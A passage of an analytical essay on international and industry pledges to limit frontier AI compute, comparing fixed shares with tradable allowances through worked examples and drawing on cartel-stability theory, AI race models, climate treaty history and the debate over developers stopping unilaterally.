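|---|---|---|---|
| A permit covers | High-stakes training, weighted by risk | Power for serving customers | Building a chip or robot |
| Who sets the cap | A regulator | An unnamed governing body, through a benchmark | The states in the deal |
| Who gets permits first | Developers, probably by auction | Companies above a size threshold, free | The highest bidders |
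| Use across borders | Not specified | Not specified | Trade is free, but caps are national |

An auction can divide permits among companies without a baseline of past use. But under Plan A each country regulates its own companies, so the governments first have to agree how many permits each of them may sell. The reviewer of Plan A expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and sees no obvious compromise. China has more robots, so the United States would object to robot caps based on existing numbers. China would object to the same rule for compute, because it would strongly favour the United States. Compute caps based on population would instead give China about four times as much as the United States.

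Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes giving other countries a share of compute for joining. The post also describes a possible second market for ordinary computers and phones. If their production roughly doubled, someone could secretly combine enough of them to train a frontier model. Governments could then cap them too, or require a design that cannot train AI.

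Christoph would spend some of the auction revenue on auditors and test facilities in countries that lack them, and let groups of countries recognise each other's audits. A developer would then need only one audit to operate in several countries. Recognising another country's audits is different from letting a permit issued in Brazil cover a training run in Texas.

Bornstein and Bedi make their allowances free mainly because they worry that having to pay would drive companies abroad. Free allowances reduce the incentive to move but do not remove it, because a company that leaves also avoids buying the extra allowances it would have needed. If the authority let it keep its free allowances, it could sell them after leaving. A scheme therefore has to take allowances back from companies that leave, as Europe's carbon market does when a plant closes.

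If permits can cross borders, a state with few developers can sell its share to companies abroad, and the cut in compute costs less overall. But each state then depends on the others' caps and audits, as European companies depended on Ukraine's when they bought its carbon credits. The United States would also have to let Chinese developers buy American compute permits, which seems very unlikely while it restricts the sale of the chips themselves. If permits cannot cross borders, each state's share is fixed and companies can trade only with others in the same state. The United States has enough large developers for such a market, but in France, Mistral would have hardly anybody to trade with.

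## Fixed shares and tradable allowances compared on one example

This example compares the two methods using invented numbers. Developer A uses 60 units of capabilities compute a year, B uses 36 and C uses 24. They agree to halve the total, from 120 units to 60. Giving up *a* units costs A and C *a*² million dollars each, and costs B half as much. B may lose less because it has paying customers waiting for its chips.

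With fixed shares and the same percentage cut for everybody, A, B and C keep 30, 18 and 12 units, at a total cost of $1,206 million. The last unit each gives up costs A $60 million, B $18 million and C $24 million.

Now suppose that the pledge issues the same 30, 18 and 12 units as allowances. At a price of *p* million dollars, A and C each give up *p*/2 units and B gives up *p*, because at that point the last unit costs each of them exactly *p*. Together they give up 2*p* units. This has to equal 60, so the price settles at 30. A buys 15 allowances, 12 from B and 3 from C. Costs and payments are in millions of dollars:

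| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Units used before the pledge | 60 | 36 | 24 | 120 |
| Units used with fixed shares | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60 |
| Cost with fixed shares | 900 | 162 | 144 | 1,206 |
| Units used with trade | 45 | 6 | 9 | 60 |
| Cost of the units given up | 225 | 450 | 225 | 900 |
| Paid for allowances | 450 | −360 | −90 | 0 |
| Cost after payments | 675 | 90 | 135 | 900 |

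Everyone saves money, but A's share of capabilities compute rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and B goes from being 50 per cent larger than C to being smaller than C.

### Who gets the savings

Trade saves $306 million, about a quarter of the cost of the fixed shares. A gets $225 million of this, B gets $72 million and C gets $9 million. A pays C $90 million, but $81 million of that only covers the cost of C's extra cuts. Bornstein and Bedi hope that small companies will earn income from selling allowances, but C keeps only a tenth of its sales revenue as profit.

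The starting allowances matter far more to C than the right to trade them. If the pledge gave C five of A's starting allowances, C would be $150 million better off under trading, and $15 million better off than before the pledge. A would pay $825 million, still less than the $900 million it pays under fixed shares, and all three developers would use the same amounts of compute as in the table.

Negotiators could in principle get the whole saving without a market by writing 45, 6 and 9 into the pledge as fixed shares. But they would have to know what each cut costs each member, and every member has a reason to exaggerate its costs. B's cost would also rise from 162 to 450 with no compensation, so somebody would have to pay B anyway. In a market, B decides what price makes a deeper cut worthwhile.

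Christoph argues that trade sends scarce compute to its "highest-value uses", which in the example means to A, the highest bidder. But A bases its bid on its own profit, some of which may come from customers it expects to take from B. Society gains nothing when a customer switches supplier, so the $306 million probably overstates what trade is worth to anyone outside the three companies. Without a law behind the pledge, a court might also see A's $360 million as a payment to a rival for competing less.

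### When one trader can move the price

The price of 30 assumes that no developer can influence it, which is unlikely in a market with three traders. In *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1982, final version 1984), Hahn worked out what happens when one large company knows that its trades change the price and the others take the price as given.

Let A be the large company. To get B and C to sell it *x* allowances, A has to offer a price of 20 + 2*x*/3, so each extra allowance makes all the others more expensive too. A therefore minimises

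(30 − *x*)² + *x* × (20 + 2*x*/3)

where the first term is the cost of its own cuts and the second is what it pays. The minimum is at *x* = 12. A buys 12 allowances instead of 15, and the price falls to 28. After payments A's cost is 660, B's is 112 and C's is 140, which adds up to 912.

If B sets the price, it sells 8 allowances instead of 12 and raises the price to 34. B's cost falls from 90 to 66, and A's rises from 675 to 731. C also gains 16 by selling at the higher price. The total cost is 916.

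Either way, market power adds only 12 or 16 to the total cost, while trade saves 306. On these numbers, market power is a weak reason to forbid trade, though members will care that it shifts money between them.

In Hahn's model, the distortion disappears if the large company starts with exactly as many allowances as it would end up with in a competitive market, because then it has no reason to trade. Company A would therefore start with 45, leaving 15 for B and C together. B and C would receive no payments from A and would bear 675 of the total cost of 900, so they would probably reject the pledge. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, adds that a regulator rarely knows enough to find the right allocation, and that politics would make that allocation hard to adopt even if it did.

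A real compute market could be more concentrated than the permit markets that worried economists. Montero notes that four companies received 43 per cent of the permits in the first phase of the American sulphur dioxide market, but that market included 110 power plants. *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the compute of the five frontier developers with the most resources. It puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents and Anthropic at probably over 1 million at the end of 2025. A market among five such companies would lack the many small traders needed to absorb what the large ones buy and sell.

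Economic theory is much less definite about such a market. Montero describes a model by Malueg and Yates in which every trader is strategic, so buyers understate what allowances are worth to them and sellers overstate it. As a result, they trade too little, though still a good deal, and the problem shrinks as the number of traders grows. Montero was not fully satisfied with the model because it restricts how companies may bid, and freer bidding would most probably permit many different outcomes. With three developers, the price might simply depend on how they bargain.

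When the members are states, a government can change the price of allowances even if its companies trade independently. It can tax exports of allowances, which makes them scarcer abroad, or subsidise something that reduces its companies' need for them. In a compute pledge, a subsidy for serving customers might reduce that need, since companies would shift chips out of research.

### Whether a unit is equally dangerous everywhere

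A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but the harm from sulphur dioxide depends on who lives downwind. In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) estimated that the American sulphur market cost 761 coal-fired generating units $200 million less in 2002 than a uniform emissions standard with the same total emissions. They also estimated that health damage from all the plants in the programme was $2.1 billion, or roughly 2 per cent, higher than if each plant had kept to its own allowances, because plants in the thinly populated West had sold allowances to plants in the Midwest and East.

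Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting one figure from the other to conclude that trade did more harm than good, because the two figures cover different sets of plants. Health damage was slightly lower under the programme than under the uniform standard. The $2.1 billion is still a good reason to ask where the allowances will go before allowing trade.

Trade may well move compute allowances to the developer where a unit is most dangerous. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that as training becomes cheaper, more developers can reach a given level of performance, but the largest investors in compute can also go further and discover new capabilities first. If some of those capabilities are dangerous, A will probably encounter them before anyone knows how to handle them. Suppose a unit at A carries twice the risk of a unit at B or C. Then the fixed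 shares give a total risk of 2 × 30 + 18 + 12 = 90, and trade raises this to 2 × 45 + 6 + 9 = 105, although the three developers use 60 units in both cases.

A might equally have the best safeguards. If a unit at A is only half as risky as one elsewhere, trade reduces the total from 45 to 37.5. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth, and it is hard to judge from compute alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", and Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm".

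The usual answer is to weight permits by risk. If A has a weight of 2, it needs two permits per unit. Of the 90 permits issued, A gets 60, B 18 and C 12. Trade can then no longer raise the weighted risk above 90. The permit price settles at about 25.7, and A buys enough for only 4.3 extra units instead of 15. The total cost is 1,157, so trade saves 49 instead of 306.

If the weight of 2 is correct, most of the saving in the unweighted market came from moving compute to where it was more dangerous. But if a unit of compute is equally risky everywhere, the regulator has given up five-sixths of the saving for no benefit. A regulator could not simply base the weight on the size of a company's training runs. In an article written with staff of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI explains that pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, took up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the European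 Union drafted its AI Act. Developers have since come to rely heavily on later stages and on data that other models generate.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also argues that compute thresholds should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. A company could easily treat an allowance as that kind of permission, especially if it has just paid $30 million for it. A pledge would need separate tests for dangerous models under either method. Christoph agrees and describes permits as one layer among several.

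### When members refuse to sell

The example so far assumes that developers care only about their own costs. If they also care about staying close to their rivals, B may not want to sell allowances to A at all. This concern could grow as AI systems take over more of the research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the United States' advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one, and argues that such a lead increasingly becomes a lead in speed, because a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. On that view, selling allowances would speed up A's research and slow B's.

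The first allowance B sells is worth about $60 million to A, and giving it up costs B about $18 million. If A's extra unit also costs B more than $42 million in lost customers, and A gains nothing from B's weaker position, they cannot agree on a price. If A gains as much from pulling ahead as B loses from falling behind, A can pay more and the trade goes through. A seller is more likely to refuse when it cares more about its position than the buyer does, or when no amount of money would make up for the loss, as a government might feel about selling to a military rival.

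However, a member that refuses on its own achieves surprisingly little:

- If C refuses to sell, A buys 14 allowances from B instead of 12 and ends up with 44 units instead of 45.
- If B refuses, A buys 9 from C and ends up with 39.

If C refused to sell, it would lose its small profit and keep only one unit from A. If B refused, it would lose a saving of 72 and keep six units from A, and C would benefit because it could then sell three times as many allowances at a price of 42. Both might prefer that A stayed at 30 units, but each has a reason to sell if it expects the other to, so they need a rule that binds them both.

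### Limits on how much one member may hold

Suppose the pledge bars any member from holding more than 60 per cent of the allowances. A then has to stop at 36 units. It buys six allowances from B, and C neither buys nor sells. A, B and C use 36, 12 and 12 units respectively, at a total cost of 1,008.

This keeps 198 of the 306 that unrestricted trade would save, although members trade only six allowances instead of fifteen. The first few trades save the most because the gap between A's costs and B's is widest then. A holding limit can therefore prevent much of the concentration while keeping most of the savings, if it leaves some room above the large member's starting share. A limit of 50 per cent would stop A from buying anything, leaving only a small trade between B and C, worth 6.

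The limit costs the seller money too. If B and C compete to sell, the price under the 60 per cent limit is 24, and after payments A's cost is 720 and B's and C's are 144 each. Compared with unrestricted trade, B loses 54, more than A or C. B would support the limit only if it cared enough about holding A to 36 units and having 12 units itself instead of 6.

B might care a lot about the second of these, because a developer probably needs some minimum amount of compute to compete at all. The cost formulas don't include such a minimum and treat each unit as only slightly more valuable than the one before. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the lack of compute a huge handicap for many Chinese and open-model companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined. If B needs ten units to compete, it will either refuse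 to go below ten or give up frontier research and sell all 18 of its allowances, in which case the pledge will have unintentionally lost a competitor.

A gentler option is to make large holdings more expensive. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, proposes limiting research compute with a hard cap, a progressive tax below it and a separate ceiling on single training runs. A similar tax would work in the example. If A pays an extra $24 million for each allowance it holds above 30, the three developers end up with 36, 12 and 12 units, just as under the 60 per cent limit, and the authority collects $144 million. Unlike the limit, the surcharge lets A exceed 36 units if it turns out to value them highly enough. The surcharge is therefore cheaper than the limit if the authority has misjudged A's costs, but it would not restrain A if its investors will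 pay anything to win.

The limit should apply to all the allowances a member holds, including those it doesn't use, because A could otherwise buy allowances only to keep them from B. Malik (2001), in *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating*, showed that a company with market power may choose to hold more permits than it needs when other companies are cheating. California's carbon market has a holding limit of this kind and counts affiliated companies together. Such a limit would not stop A from paying B to do research with B's own allowances and hand over the results.

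Trade does not always increase the largest member's share. If A's loss from giving up *a* units were *a*²/4 instead of *a*², with everything else unchanged, A would become a seller and its share would fall from 50 to 43 per cent. Large developers with many customers might be in that position. The direction of trade depends on which member loses most from giving up a unit, and a pledge might have to run for a year before anybody knew which member that was.

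The AI Futures Project's Plan A addresses concentration by making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, though Growiec and colleagues point out that its chip permits would leave ownership with a narrow group. If developer A had to publish what it learned from its 45 units, B and C would lose much less by selling allowances to it. Publication might protect small members better than a holding limit, at least in a pledge that includes all the important developers.

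### When each method fits

Trade is worthwhile only if the same percentage cut hurts some members much more than others. If the last unit had cost A, B and C the same amount under the fixed shares, nobody would have traded, and the registry and market would have added expense without any benefit. Trade also works better when there are many traders, a unit is about equally dangerous everywhere, and members care more about money than about each other's progress. Developers in one country, under one regulator, come closer to meeting these conditions than rival states do. Trade also suits a pledge that lasts for years, since a market takes time to set up.

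Fixed shares are better than tradable allowances for a short pledge among a few rivals. They are probably also better for one between the United States and China, because neither would want to sell research capacity to the other. They also suit the most dangerous activities. A pledge can combine the two methods, for example with a fixed ceiling on any single training run and tradable allowances for smaller experiments.

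Trading makes no sense for most safety duties, however. Lawmakers have let people trade obligations concerning endangered species, wetlands and vehicle mileage, but Weisbach (2023) observes in *Regulatory Trading* that trading is rare outside environmental and natural resources law. If A pays C to test C's model twice, A's model is still untested. The same is true of protecting a model against theft, admitting outside evaluators, or waiting before using a new model in research. A can hire C's staff to test A's model, but A must remain responsible for having it tested.

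Safety research is an exception, because other developers can use published results. In its proposals for pacing the US frontier, the AI Futures Project would let companies meet a minimum share for safety research by donating compute to outside nonprofits. Members could also pay each other to do the research. It would make sense for A to pay C, for example, if C had better safety researchers.

C could sell research it was going to do anyway, which would reduce the total amount done. Suppose the three owe 12 units of safety research in proportion to their size, so 6 from A, 3.6 from B and 2.4 from C, and C already does 5. With fixed duties, the total is 14.6 units. If C can sell its surplus of 2.6 to A, A does that much less and the total falls to 12. A pledge could avoid this by letting members sell only research beyond what they did before they joined. Even then, A would have to do some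 of its safety research itself, because it is unlikely to give a competitor its unreleased models.

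## Whether members join a pledge and stay in it

Nobody can force a sovereign state to accept a limit on compute, or force a company to accept one until a legislature acts, so a member will leave a pledge if it expects to do better outside. Economists call a pledge stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) devised this test in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* to predict which price cartels would last. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, and Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied it to pollution treaties, with discouraging results.

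### Why only three members stay

Suppose there are n identical developers. Each unit of restraint by one developer raises every developer's payoff by b, because it lowers a risk they share. A developer that exercises q units of restraint also gives up q²/2 of its own payoff.

An outsider counts only its own benefit, so it chooses q = b, where one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. If k members maximise their combined payoff, they count the benefit to all k of them and restrain themselves by kb each. In units of b², the payoffs are

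member: k²/2 + n − k

outsider: k² + n − k − 1/2

A member that leaves a pledge of k becomes an outsider to a pledge of k − 1. Staying therefore pays only if

k²/2 + n − k ≥ (k − 1)² + n − (k − 1) − 1/2

which simplifies to (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0. So no more than three members stay, however many developers there are, and with three members each is exactly indifferent between staying and leaving. With five developers and b = 1, the figures are:

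| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total restraint |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 9 | 16.5 | 17 |
| 5 | 12.5 | – | 25 |

Each of the five developers would be much better off if all of them joined the pledge than if none did, getting 12.5 instead of 4.5. But a developer that leaves the full pledge gets 16.5, because the other four still restrain themselves a good deal and it no longer has to.

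A stable pledge of three members would cover only a small fraction of the almost 200 states in a climate treaty, but it could include all the leading AI developers. In late 2026 the strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A pledge between the United States and China needs only two members. But if Meta and SpaceXAI count as well, a pledge of three delivers only 11 of a possible 25 units of restraint.

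Even this may be too optimistic, because the formula leaves out the customers that a member loses to rivals. Losing them makes leaving more attractive than the table suggests.

Barrett tried other formulas for costs and benefits and found that a pledge with many members can be stable, but only when it achieves little more than the countries would have achieved separately. The White House accord seems similar, since its signatories were already taking some of the measures it lists.

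### Payments between members

Members could pay outsiders to join. In the table, a fourth developer gets 10.5 outside a pledge of three and 9 inside a pledge of four, so it would need 1.5 to join. The other three each gain 2.5 when it joins, so each could pay it 0.5 and still be better off by 2.

However, each of the three then has 8.5 and could get 10.5 by leaving the pledge. Carraro and Siniscalco concluded that payments among identical members enlarge a pledge only if some of them are committed to staying. If the three could not leave, they could pay the other two developers 4 each to join and stay, and each of the three would still have 9.8 instead of 6.5. A law could commit the three to staying if they had the same host state.

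Payments matter more when members differ. Suppose A values each unit of restraint at 3 and B values it at 1, with the same costs as before. Without a pledge, A restrains itself by 3 units and B by 1, for payoffs of 7.5 and 3.5. If they maximise their joint payoff, each restrains itself by 4 units, and A gets 16 while B gets nothing. B will refuse unless A pays it at least 3.5, and A can pay up to 8.5 without ending up worse off than with no pledge.

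With s members who have the same costs but different benefits b, payments can hold the pledge together if

(s − 2) × (sum of b)² ≤ (2s − 3) × (sum of b²)

For identical members, this gives the old limit of three. But if one of five developers values restraint seven times as much as each of the others, the left side is 363 and the right side is 371, so all five can stay. The large member has to pay the others 46 each, or 184 in total, which leaves it only 4 better off than if it left.

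A member with that much at stake will restrain itself a lot even without a pledge. In the example, it restrains itself by 7 units, and the other four by a combined 4. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) uses this reasoning to explain why larger NATO members spent a larger share of their income on defence than smaller ones.

Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week training delay are small examples of this kind of restraint. It is hard to say which AI developer has the most at stake, because the leader has the most valuable business to lose in a disaster but also the best chance of winning the race.

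### Experiments with unequal players

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested whether unequal players can avoid a shared loss. In the experiment, 240 students played in groups of six. Each student had €40 and could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If a group's fund fell short of €120, everyone in the group had a 50 per cent chance of losing their remaining money.

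A computer made the payments in the first three rounds. In the equal groups it paid €2 a round for everybody. In the unequal groups it paid €4 for three of the players and nothing for the other three, who therefore began the free rounds with €40 against €28. Half the groups could also announce, twice, how much they planned to give, though nothing bound them to it. Ten groups played each version:

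| | Groups that reached €120, no announcements | With announcements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the unequal groups that succeeded, the difference between richer and poorer players had mostly evened out by the end, because the richer players gave more and showed early that they would. Each version had ten groups, so a gap between five successes and two could easily be luck. The direction of the gap is plausible, though, and the announcements helped unequal groups most.

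In *Combined inequality in wealth and risk leads to disaster in the climate change game*, Burton-Chellew, May and West (2013) varied players' risk of loss as well as their wealth. Groups did worst when the poorer players also faced the greater risk, because the richer players, who could best afford to contribute, then had the least reason to. An AI pledge would have the same problem if the largest developers believed their own safeguards protected them.

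These players knew exactly how much they needed to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that most groups reached the threshold when they were told what it was. When groups knew only a range, they nearly always gave too little to be safe. Nobody knows how much restraint would make AI development safe, so this result is more worrying for a compute pledge than the findings about inequality. But companies that deal with each other every month have much more reason to keep their word than students who play for €40 and never meet again.

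### Models of AI races

The theory of pollution treaties doesn't include a prize for coming first, which is central to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the paper's model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

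A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If nobody knows anyone's capability, even their own, each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that is more than 1. If everybody knows everything, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. The runner-up could win by cutting its safety to s − Δ, but letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. It therefore holds back as long as s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level, up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

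| | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Mergers and friendlier rivals reduce the danger, but public knowledge of capabilities increases it, which is a problem for pledges that rely on audits and disclosure. The finding about public knowledge follows from an assumption that each team chooses its level of safety only once. A team that learns it is slightly behind therefore cannot offer to slow down if the leader does, and can only take more risk.

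Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed whenever they like, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Meanwhile the level of capability that is safe rises at a fixed speed g. Once the better of the two firms' models is above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment, with hazard λ, and it ends both firms' profits for good. Capability raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If λ is constant above the safe level, there are three cases:

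- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot settle into a safe pace together.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a constant race is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader at the safe level would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

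The thresholds depend on how much profit growth a firm gains by racing, which it must weigh against the hazard. Racing is faster than the safe pace by 1 − g. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both keep the safe pace. A leader whose rival races anyway would give up more by slowing, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows.

In the middle case of one of the model's examples, a leader that keeps to the safe pace until a determined rival catches up earns only 1.5 per cent less than one that races throughout. So restraint by one firm can be nearly worthwhile even when nobody follows. But this applies to a leader near the safe level. If safety research is far behind, the leader races forever because it would lose too much by waiting.

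Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found. In their analysis, a firm's newest AI model stays hidden for some time before release, so its rival notices a broken promise late. Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, the hazard is constant and the discount rate is 3. At a hazard of 0.6, the firms can keep to the safe pace only if models stay hidden for less than 0.09 units of time, which don't correspond to months. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit rises to 0.61. The less dangerous the firms think racing is, the sooner they need to detect a broken promise. For a pledge that allows members to respond to one, this analysis seems a better guide to disclosure than Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model.

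In other recent models, whether players pause depends heavily on what they want. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses while its rival races therefore loses security, so both race. The formula leaves out the disaster itself, so this result is more or less assumed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the harm from uncontrolled AI and the gap between two states, and argues that a frontrunner may pause from a position of strength while a laggard is tempted to neglect safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players that learn about safety equally fast, so it is of little use for studying members of unequal size.

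### How much a first defector gains

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study an agreement between two powers that rests on special AI chips. A processor on each chip could prove what the chip had computed, or block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie set the value of the agreement at 1 and the value of winning a race at W, and treat losing the race as being as bad as a catastrophe, with a value of 0. If D is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and P is the chance that the first side to defect wins, both sides stay as long as

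W × (1 − D) × P < 1

They suggest that W is at most 1.5 and D at least 10 per cent. The agreement then holds if P, a defector's chance of winning, is below 0.74, or odds of about three to one. If W is 2, P has to be below 0.56 unless D is also much higher.

The figure of 10 per cent comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, half of whom put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. Aarne and Petrie raised this to 10 per cent because the respondents had allowed for the possibility that states would cooperate. Stability depends on what the governments concerned believe, which may be quite different.

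They also concede that states would probably rather lose to other humans than to AI. This preference weakens the agreement. If losing to other humans is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on P falls from 0.74 to about 0.68.

The same formula describes the decision to join. For a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning, staying out is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 and the agreement is worth 1, so it stays out. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above one in six, or if the laggard offered concessions that made the agreement worth at least 8 per cent more to it. China, as the laggard, might have to offer the United States such concessions, perhaps by accepting stricter inspections or a smaller share of compute.

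Aarne and Petrie think chips that only report forbidden work would probably hold an agreement together better than chips that block it. Under a reporting agreement, if one side cheats, the other can start racing at once. But if one side gets around the blocks on its chips, its rival's chips stay locked, which raises P.

### Conditional promises and fast detection

A member of a pledge can promise to restrain itself for only as long as all the others do. Suppose all five developers in the table promise this. If one leaves, the others stop cooperating too, and the developer that left gets 4.5 instead of 16.5, so none of them wants to leave.

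The remaining four would rather continue without the deserter and get 9 each than carry out their threat and get 4.5 each, and the deserter may well count on that. Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't have this problem because, in the range of hazards where they need the threat, racing is the best response to a rival that races. Such a threat is probably more believable between two members than among five.

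A developer gains more by cheating secretly than by leaving openly, since the others don't adjust. One that secretly breaks a five-member pledge gets 20.5 instead of 12.5, a gain of 8 in every period until the others notice. If they then give up the pledge, it loses 8 in every period afterwards. So the cheater gains overall if more than half of the time that matters passes before anyone detects it. In a race that lasts 18 months, auditors would have at most nine months to detect cheating, and less if a lead gained early is hard to reverse.

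*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a leading and a following country can sustain a joint pause. In the model, each country pays for enough monitoring to deter the other from a secret advance, and the pause is sustainable only while that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that cheats in the second year reaches the frontier faster than one that cheats at the start, and the other has less time to respond. With Gan's numbers, the pause is sustainable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes agreement impossible from the first day.

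These dates are only illustrations because the payoffs behind them are assumptions. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would pause development for five years. A cap on new chips would help a pause last longer. So would joint safety research, which Gan estimates would extend it to 25.5 months.

### Penalties and the exits from Kyoto

The United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol before it took effect, and Canada left just before the first commitment period ended. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries only or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway, with an emissions target 7 per cent below 1990 levels, but never asked the Senate to ratify it. President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

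In the theory of stable pledges, a country that stays out suffers because the remaining members do less. But the European Union kept its target of 8 per cent after the United States left, so the United States lost almost nothing. Its exit also gave the other members more bargaining power. The protocol could take effect only if industrialised countries with at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 emissions ratified it, and without the United States, nearly all the other large emitters had to ratify. Russia, Japan and Canada used this bargaining power to win bigger allowances for their forests.

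A participation threshold protects members from restraining themselves while the largest developers stay out, but it also allows any member whose participation is essential to demand better terms. Google would have that power in a pledge among AI companies.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to lose 1.3 tonnes of its next allowance for every excess tonne, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it was leaving. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said this would save about 14 billion Canadian dollars in foreign credits, and argued that the protocol could not work because it did not bind the United States or China. The exit took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before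 the commitment period ended.

The penalty could not have worked on a country that was prepared to leave, because it came out of a future allowance, and Canada refused to accept a limit for the next period. A compute pledge could avoid this problem by taking deposits in advance. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, showed that players will contribute if each first pays a large enough deposit and gets it back only after doing its part. In the table, a member that openly leaves a pledge of k members gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, so the deposit must be at least 4 with five members and 31.5 with ten. AI developers worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have to deposit very large sums, and someone they all trust would have to hold the money.

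Penalties for states range from mild to severe. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, contrasts such sanctions with a system in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. This system would make it very hard to gain from cheating, but it would also let one government shut down another's AI industry over an unrelated dispute. I expect few governments would accept that.

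### Benefits reserved for members

A pledge can also reserve benefits for its members. The Montreal Protocol banned its members from importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later extended the ban to some products that contained them. A country that stayed out lost export markets, and it lost more of them as more countries joined. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus modelled a similar arrangement for carbon, in which members charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, almost no countries joined without the tariff, but a fairly low tariff was enough to keep a large group of countries in.

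For AI developers, the benefit reserved for members could be advanced chips, cloud computing, shared safety research or an approval that customers look for. Chips are the most valuable. The United States already restricts sales of the best ones to China, so it cannot threaten China with a restriction that is largely in place. It could offer to relax the restriction if China joined, but the extra chips would make a later exit by China more dangerous. Safety research is a poor reward because members want outsiders to use it too, so they should publish it.

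### Whether a developer should stop alone

In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, started a dispute about what a developer should do if no pledge comes about. In *Against SURA* (short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), he criticised the view that safety-minded companies, their employees and even whole countries must stop at once, whatever their rivals do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's case against a company stopping now. Alexander thinks a global pause, which he calls Plan A, would be best but probably won't happen. He calls everything else Plan C, and thinks its success depends on safety-minded companies being ahead when AI becomes dangerous, so that they can use their lead to make it safe. A company that stops now would give up that lead and, Alexander thinks, do little to bring about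 a global pause.

Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize. Decker argues that companies can afford costly precautions only if they have a lead and some market power, so a pause by the leaders would let the others catch up and push everyone towards riskier strategies.

Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may well fail and calls this Alexander's best point. But he thinks a company needs a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and that people who resign in protest raise awareness. He expects reasonable forms of stopping to help even under Plan C, though he isn't sure.

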